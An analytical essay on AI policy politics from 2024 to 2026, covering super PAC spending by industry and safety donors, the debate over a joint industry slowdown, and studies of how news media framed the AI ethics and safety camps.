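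Bores lost to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* cautions against crediting the industry with the result, because Lasher was the favourite throughout. The retiring congressman and the governor had endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg gave his campaign at least $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" interested in the seat that he would not take his cues from either.

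Leading the Future also lost some support because of the win. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he wouldn't give again.

#### The November results

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, other safety donors |
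| Aim | One light national set of rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call. They make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing Wired, reports that the group lost most of its competitive races. The biggest loss was in South Carolina, where Republican senator Darline Graham was defending a seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts the spending on her at more than $4.1 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives $4.8 million and attributes it to a newer super PAC closely linked to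 the network. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* divides that sum between the two groups.

The two networks together put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS. Neither network can therefore claim to have decided who controls Congress. Some candidates backed by Public First also lost, including several Republicans.

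The choice of candidates also doesn't fit the labels "for" and "against" regulation very well. In May, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future was supporting Jay Obernolte in California. Two months later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits for large developers. His support for preemption probably attracted the network. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

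Musk fits the labels least. He signed the pause letter in 2023, supported SB 1047 in 2024, and spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, much of it for Republicans whose party leaders opposed state AI laws. His total was several times what the two AI networks spent combined, and he might have wanted many things from it besides AI rules.

### The argument over slowing down

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together. Outside evaluators such as METR would work in the companies' offices, with their own desks, badges and company laptops, to verify the slowdown. Within a day, Altman had committed OpenAI to the same arrangement, according to Townhall. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

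This dispute is hard to describe as safety against innovation. Two of the industry's most prominent chief executives were asking for slower innovation, and David Sacks, a former official who had spent years defending the industry from regulation, objected. He replied that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, which Bolt (2026) reported under the headline *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

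He was right that any one company can slow down alone. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies and cartels. Amodei therefore wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions", and Sacks called the result a cartel.

Both descriptions are plausible. A company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone much safer, so a sincere company has a reason to want a joint slowdown, but a cartel would give the same reason. The terms of any agreement would matter more than the essay: whether a public body supervises it, whether it ends on a fixed date, and whether it stops new companies from catching up.

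Trump was also hard to place on one side. He said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", then on 29 September signed an accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken very different approaches to SB 53, but both later backed another AI bill, SB 813.

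The capture charge continued after the election. The next morning, McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, included among the day's main items that Sacks was still worried about capture. They also described an expectation that the new Democratic majority would summon Musk, Altman and Amodei alike. Many voters may not have cared about the differences between the companies. Miller and colleagues quote a Republican lobbyist who said that "beat China" did not resonate. Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia, attacked "tech titans" for building bunkers while warning that their own product risks human extinction. His complaint applies to companies that warn about the risks as well as to those that dismiss the warnings.

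### A real split or a common strategy

One reading of this record is that the industry really is divided. Anthropic backed SB 53 and spent tens of millions of dollars supporting candidates who wanted stricter rules, while OpenAI's president funded the other side. OpenAI's employees then forced him to reconsider, so there is disagreement within companies as well as between them. The sums spent suggest that the dispute was not just for show, and Anthropic's spending also helped make it enemies in an administration that had power over its business.

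The other reading is that companies expect some regulation and are competing to shape it. They became more receptive to less burdensome bills. OpenAI wanted its federal agreements to count as compliance with state law. Anthropic asked for audits and named an evaluator it found acceptable. Even Leading the Future said in substance, after Bores's defeat, that it wanted "smart and strong guardrails". NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI.

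The two readings overlap, since a company can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer the law that burdens it least. Some kinds of conduct would help to separate them:

- **Supporting a rule that costs the company more than its rivals.** Liability is a good test for Anthropic because the Townhall column says it would be expensive for the company. For OpenAI, a test would be a state law that gives no credit for federal agreements.
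- **Keeping the same position when a bill is likely to become law.** Praising a bill that is going to fail costs nothing.
- **Asking for the same thing in private as in public.** OpenAI's letter about SB 53 became public only because a former AI policy researcher posted it on X.
- **Accepting an evaluator that the company didn't choose and its investors don't fund,** and letting that evaluator publish findings that would hurt sales.
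- **Slowing down without asking for anything in return,** as Sacks suggested. The pause would have to cost the company something, and it would be more convincing if it didn't follow an accident.

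## What the coverage shows, and whether journalists saw an alliance

So far, the evidence that news coverage changed frames has come from individual stories. Fortune's 2024 report on SB 1047 fits the safety-versus-innovation frame well, but someone who wanted to show the opposite could have picked different stories. Content analysis reduces this problem because researchers collect thousands of articles by a fixed rule, sort them into categories and count the articles in each.

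To measure this change, a study would need to cover the same outlets from 2023 to at least 2025 and categorize ethics and safety separately. No published study seems to do both. Several come close, and their numbers are still useful, partly because they correct some impressions that the prominent stories give.

### Studies that end too early

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. Software then assigned "semantic frames" to the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. Unlike a frame in Entman's sense, a semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles. A warning, for example, has a speaker and a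 topic.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch (35% by one reader's count and 31% by the other's) and about two-thirds of those from after it (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled.

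This is good evidence that coverage became more alarmed in early 2023. It can't show what happened next, because the sample ends on 31 May 2023, almost a year before the California Senate first voted on SB 1047. The danger frames also don't separate the camps, since they include sentences about both extinction and exam cheating. One result does point towards the later stories, in that sentences about AI increasingly mentioned powerful people, such as executives and lawmakers, well before there was a frontier bill to debate.

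Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used the categories "caution" and "innovation", which sound closer to the question. Their sample has 12,924 articles from 12 newspapers and news sites in North America, China, India and the Middle East, of which 8,924 are about AI and 4,000 are comparison articles about other subjects. Two language models stated the moral of each story in a sentence and reduced it to a few keywords. Words such as "risk", "safety", "ethics" and "fairness" counted as caution, and words such as "growth", "progress" and "opportunity" counted as innovation, so a story could count as both or neither.

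North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. Piper and Pearman mostly reject the explanation that North Americans worry more about AI, because North American newspapers were negative in general. They estimate that 33.1% of these newspapers' articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of their articles about other things. Adjusting for tone shrank the gap in cautionary morals to 5.0 points.

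Adjusting for tone may overcorrect. Under the published instructions, tone is rated by how a story represents AI, and a story that represents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral too. The adjustment therefore removes some of the difference in caution about AI. The true difference is probably between the two figures.

The study compares regions and reports no trend over time. Its sample ends on 9 September 2024, after California's legislature passed SB 1047 but before Newsom vetoed it. The caution list is a bigger problem because it groups "fairness" and "justice" with "safety" and "security". If the Washington Post had switched from covering biased hiring software to covering bioweapons, its caution score could have stayed the same.

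### Which harms the news covered

Two papers by the same team divide the harms more finely. Both use English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, found through the same news database, so they overlap and shouldn't count as independent findings.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported a negative effect of AI. About half (50.6%) covered what it calls societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% and privacy in 13.6%. Existential risks, which include loss of control as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24%.

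That last figure is low for a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. The quarrel between ethicists and "doomers" produced famous stories, but it seems to have been a small part of what people read about AI's dangers. The figure is approximate, because the harms were sorted by GPT-4o, a language model whose labels often differed from those of the human coders. The researchers kept only the six categories, out of twelve, in which the model found at least 70% of the examples that people had found. One of the categories they dropped was "structure and power". Concentrated corporate power is one of the ethics camp's main subjects, so the count may be missing some of its concerns.

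The team's other paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), classifies harms more reliably. It sorts the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. Of the American articles, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes dangerous capabilities. Neither category matches a camp exactly, but nothing here suggests that one camp's subjects had crowded out the other's by late 2024.

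More surprisingly, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing American outlets, compared with 24.9% from left-wing ones. This is because right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error when she was eight months pregnant.

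This is the same ambiguity that Vance exploited in Paris when he used "bias" to mean political slant. A count of articles about discrimination can rise because newspapers are listening to the ethics camp or because they are attacking it. The category for system failures has a similar split. Left-wing outlets wrote about weak guardrails on chatbots, while right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might wipe out humanity. So before the 2024 election, some of the outlets politically closest to Vance were publishing the fears he dismissed a few months later.

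### Studies with the right months or the right question

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers the later period but has no earlier baseline. It analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, a year that included the veto, the Paris summit and the Senate's vote against the moratorium. It found 18.3% of the coverage positive and 5.1% negative, and strongly slanted headlines leaned towards opportunity rather than risk.

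This finding is hard to compare with that of Ryazanov and colleagues, because one study rated headlines and the other labelled sentences, with different software and different outlets. Together they don't establish that alarm had given way to optimism. Two of the five main themes in the headlines were about stocks and market growth, so some of the optimism may be about share prices and have little to do with AI policy. Positive coverage also wasn't new. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics.

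The largest sample covers the periods before and after the change. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025. Its main topics include "Regulation and Ethical Concerns" and "Global Competition and Innovation". The first combines the ethics camp's concerns with regulation of every kind, so an article about SB 1047 and an article about biased policing would presumably both fall under it.

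Other researchers have asked better questions about earlier periods. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, read 306 items in four Spanish newspapers from January 2020 to August 2024. They found an imbalance in how the newspapers represented digital rights groups and corporate lobbyists when describing the conflict between them. They also thought the coverage seemed written more for politicians and experts than for the people the law protects. The study comes close to Entman's questions about who the sides are and whom the reporter quotes, but it covers one law in one country.

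Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied both frames and "standing", which is whether a newspaper treats someone as a participant whose views count. Studying standing would be a good way to find out whether ethics researchers lost their place in the debate, but the articles in this study, from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the US, end in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

Suitable categories exist as well. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes earlier work that proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. The first three correspond roughly to the safety camp, the accelerationists and the ethics camp. But that work measured the volume and sentiment of the news, and those measures wouldn't show which camps were in conflict with each other.

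Some academic writing treats the change as established anyway. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that a "counter-narrative emphasizing rapid innovation and geopolitical competition" eclipsed the debate on safety and ethics. This may be right, but the paper analyses the language of AI executives and illustrates its argument with the international summits, so it should not be cited as a measurement of news coverage.

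### Four stories that nearly described an alliance

Content analyses can't show whether journalists noticed ethics and safety groups working together, because none of them coded for it. For now, the only way to find out is to read individual stories closely.

The CalMatters report on SB 1047, which The Markup published in August 2024, contained most of the material for a story about an alliance. It linked OpenAI's whistleblowers to the 2021 protests over the firing of the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. It also mentioned a former Instagram employee who had co-sponsored a California law that lets workers talk about discrimination even if they have signed non-disclosure agreements, and it reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had helped add the whistleblower protections to SB 1047.

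Bauer-Kahan also wrote AB 2930, the discrimination bill. The story doesn't mention this, so only readers who already knew it would realise that one legislator was working on both camps' bills. The story also doesn't name or quote the fired leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. It accurately presents them and the OpenAI whistleblowers as workers who stood up to their employers, which makes the question of camps irrelevant.

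Lovely (2024) described the sides most explicitly. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, written for The Nation, he portrayed "AI's capitalists" as defending their interests against civil society groups, workers and the public. He quoted Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, who asked who should decide what counts as safe and said the people currently deciding were so few that they could "fit in a minivan". Lovely quoted no ethics researcher, but Olle, who belonged to neither camp, used the ethics camp's argument about concentrated power to support a safety bill.

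He also turned the ethics camp's distraction argument against SB 1047's opponents, saying they were bringing up extinction to distract people from what the bill required. Both arguments could be right, since talking about a far-fetched danger can help a company look powerful or make a bill look silly.

News reporting caught up within weeks, at least on unions. In September 2024, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* described "odd political coalitions", with Elon Musk on the same side as social justice groups and labour unions. Nancy Pelosi, the progressive congressman Ro Khanna and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen were on the other side. The story reported that SB 1047 wasn't designed around the main concerns of the actors or the women's groups, and suggested that they saw strategic value in joining. It described the alliance carefully, but the new partners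 did not come from the ethics camp.

The clearest statement about the two camps came ten months later in a Fortune newsletter column, *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025). Goldman wrote that accelerationists had almost entirely displaced a "diverse coalition" of people who worked on ethics and safety under Biden. She recalled that the two camps "often disagreed on priorities and tone" but said both wanted guardrails. She expected any comeback to come from public backlash after something went wrong, not from philosophical argument. The column quotes nobody from either camp, so it gives only Goldman's view of their relationship.

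### Twelve stories compared

The table compares twelve stories from 2024 to 2026 on the same questions. An "ethics voice" is a person or group from the ethics camp, quoted directly or through a letter. A "wider alliance" means the story describes safety advocates, or supporters of a safety measure, as part of a broader coalition but does not present that coalition as a union of the two camps. A dash marks a story excluded from the count of ethics voices.

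| Story | Sides | Ethics voice | Relationship between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, July 2024 | Safety experts; venture capitalists | No | Neither |
| The Markup, August 2024 | Whistleblowers and the bill's supporters; technology companies and investors | No | Neither |
| Lovely in The Nation, August 2024 | Civil society, workers and the public; "AI's capitalists" | No | Wider alliance |
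| The Verge, September 2024 | Unions, women's groups and Musk; AI companies, investors and some Democrats | No | Wider alliance |
| AP, February 2025 | America, Europe and China | No | Neither |
| CyberScoop, February 2025 | Safety; deregulation | No | Neither |
| The Independent, February 2025 | Experts worried about bias; the British government | Yes, Ada Lovelace Institute | Neither |
| Goldman in Fortune, July 2025 | Ethics and safety camps; accelerationists | No | Allies |
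| StateScoop, 2025 | Advocacy groups petitioning Newsom | Yes, Center for AI and Digital Policy | Neither |
| AFP, March 2026 | A coalition of left, right and religious groups | – | Wider alliance |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, April 2026 | The safety movement and its new allies; Meta, OpenAI and Trump's technology supporters | – | Wider alliance |
| Broadband Breakfast, December 2026 | A state legislator, a trade group and a privacy group | Yes, EPIC | Neither |

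One story presents the ethics and safety camps as allies, four describe a wider alliance, and seven do neither. None presents the camps as rivals. Three of the ten stories in the count quote someone from the ethics camp.

These totals are illustrative and do not measure coverage overall. The sample favours stories that were prominent or seemed likely to mention an alliance, so it probably overstates how often reporters noticed one. The totals would also change with the addition of a single story, such as the 2024 CalMatters story with Alex Hanna's complaint about SB 1047. Four of eleven stories would then have an ethics voice, and one would arguably show the camps as rivals.

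The coding also depends on judgement. The Verge quoted the president of the National Organization for Women, and CyberScoop quoted a voting rights expert from the Brennan Center. Counting both as ethics voices would raise the total from three to five out of ten. EPIC was counted, but it is a borderline case because it is a privacy group with interests well beyond AI.

Even so, in each story that included an ethics group, the event itself made the group relevant. The British government had just told its AI institute to ignore bias, the groups in StateScoop had written to the governor, and EPIC was on the panel that Broadband Breakfast was covering. For the stories about SB 1047 and the Paris summit, a reporter would have had to seek out an ethics group.

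### Explanations for what reporters missed

The simplest explanation is that there was little alliance to report. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League did not join the main coalitions, so reporters can't be blamed for not describing them as part of an alliance. AFP described the 2026 declaration as a meeting of left, right and religious groups, which was a better summary of its signatories than "ethics and safety" would have been. Still, TechEquity and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had supported safety bills while working on their own subjects, and no story in the table treats this as news.

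Reporters' beats may account for some of the silence, because reporters tend to go back to the same few sources. Ryazanov and colleagues cite older research in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in American and British coverage. In another sample, one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles. If a handful of reporters stopped calling ethics researchers, it could noticeably change what the public read.

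But these habits existed before 2023, when ethics researchers were getting plenty of attention, so they don't explain why the stories changed. Goldman's work suggests that the timing of political decisions mattered more. In July 2024, reporting on a bill that was about to get a final vote, she wrote about safety against innovation, with no ethicists on either side. A year later, in a column written the day after Trump signed his AI orders, she wrote about the ethics and safety camps losing together. She had the same employer and beat both times. One reporter is thin evidence, but this is what one would expect if a pending decision pushes people on neither side out of a story.

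Participants noticed the same pressure. In *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, Gandhi (2024) told CalMatters readers that headlines might make them think SB 1047 was a fight between people who would protect innovation and people who would "regulate it away". His group co-sponsored the bill, so he had an interest in getting rid of that frame. But he was right that it favoured his opponents, because it assumed that the bill would reduce innovation, which was one of the main things in dispute.

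Coverage of a vote can still show an alliance, however. While Newsom's decision was pending, The Verge found a strange coalition because its members all wanted him to sign. Such coverage leaves out people who take no side, and in 2024 they included most of the ethics camp's best-known members.

The word "safety", which reporters in Paris had used for very different concerns, probably also hid the alliance. If a reporter calls everyone who wants AI regulated a "safety advocate", readers can't tell that an anti-discrimination group supporting a frontier bill is allied with people who have different concerns. Piper and Pearman's caution category puts these allies under one label, so the alliance doesn't show up in their data either.

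Broader categories for the people in a story have a similar effect. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that presented AI as a power struggle among governments, corporations, experts and citizens. That account may well be accurate, but Gebru and Hinton would both count as "experts", so their disagreement wouldn't show.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because loose language is common in AI news and might have nothing to do with the camps. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, which examined 223 newspaper articles from the US, France and China on open and closed AI, also said that inaccurate usage hindered the debate.

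Some critics think journalists missed a different set of relationships. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that two communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists (an online movement interested in improving human reasoning), shape the discussion of AI risk and that coverage should say so. For example, The Nation describes Lovely as a freelance journalist but does not mention that he is an effective altruist, which Scott Alexander pointed out when discussing his work for Jacobin. Readers might have judged his picture of industry against everyone else a little differently if they had known. That doesn't make his reporting wrong, and much of what he wrote about SB 1047 matches the bill's text.

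The criticism also weakens the idea that reporters were too slow to describe an alliance. If safety groups were recruiting partners for their own campaign, calling the result a broad coalition could make it look more spontaneous than it was. Reporters would do best to describe the coalition and name its organisers, as AFP did when it identified Max Tegmark as one of the declaration's coordinators.

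Opinion writers saw a possible alliance between the camps before news reporters did. Lovely had framed the debate as capitalists against everyone else by August 2024, and Rob Wiblin, Dean Ball and Scott Alexander were debating a "popular front" that autumn. Among the news stories in the table, The Verge's was almost as early, but it described a coalition with unions and women's groups. Goldman's column followed in July 2025.

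The opinion writers could discuss an alliance without a news event, an advantage that has little to do with insight. Wiblin, Ball and Alexander were discussing whether people they knew should form one, and Lovely wanted his readers to take a side. News reporters usually need an event, such as a letter, a vote or a public statement. AFP got one in March 2026, when ethics and safety figures signed the same declaration, but even then the presence of Steve Bannon and church leaders made a better story.
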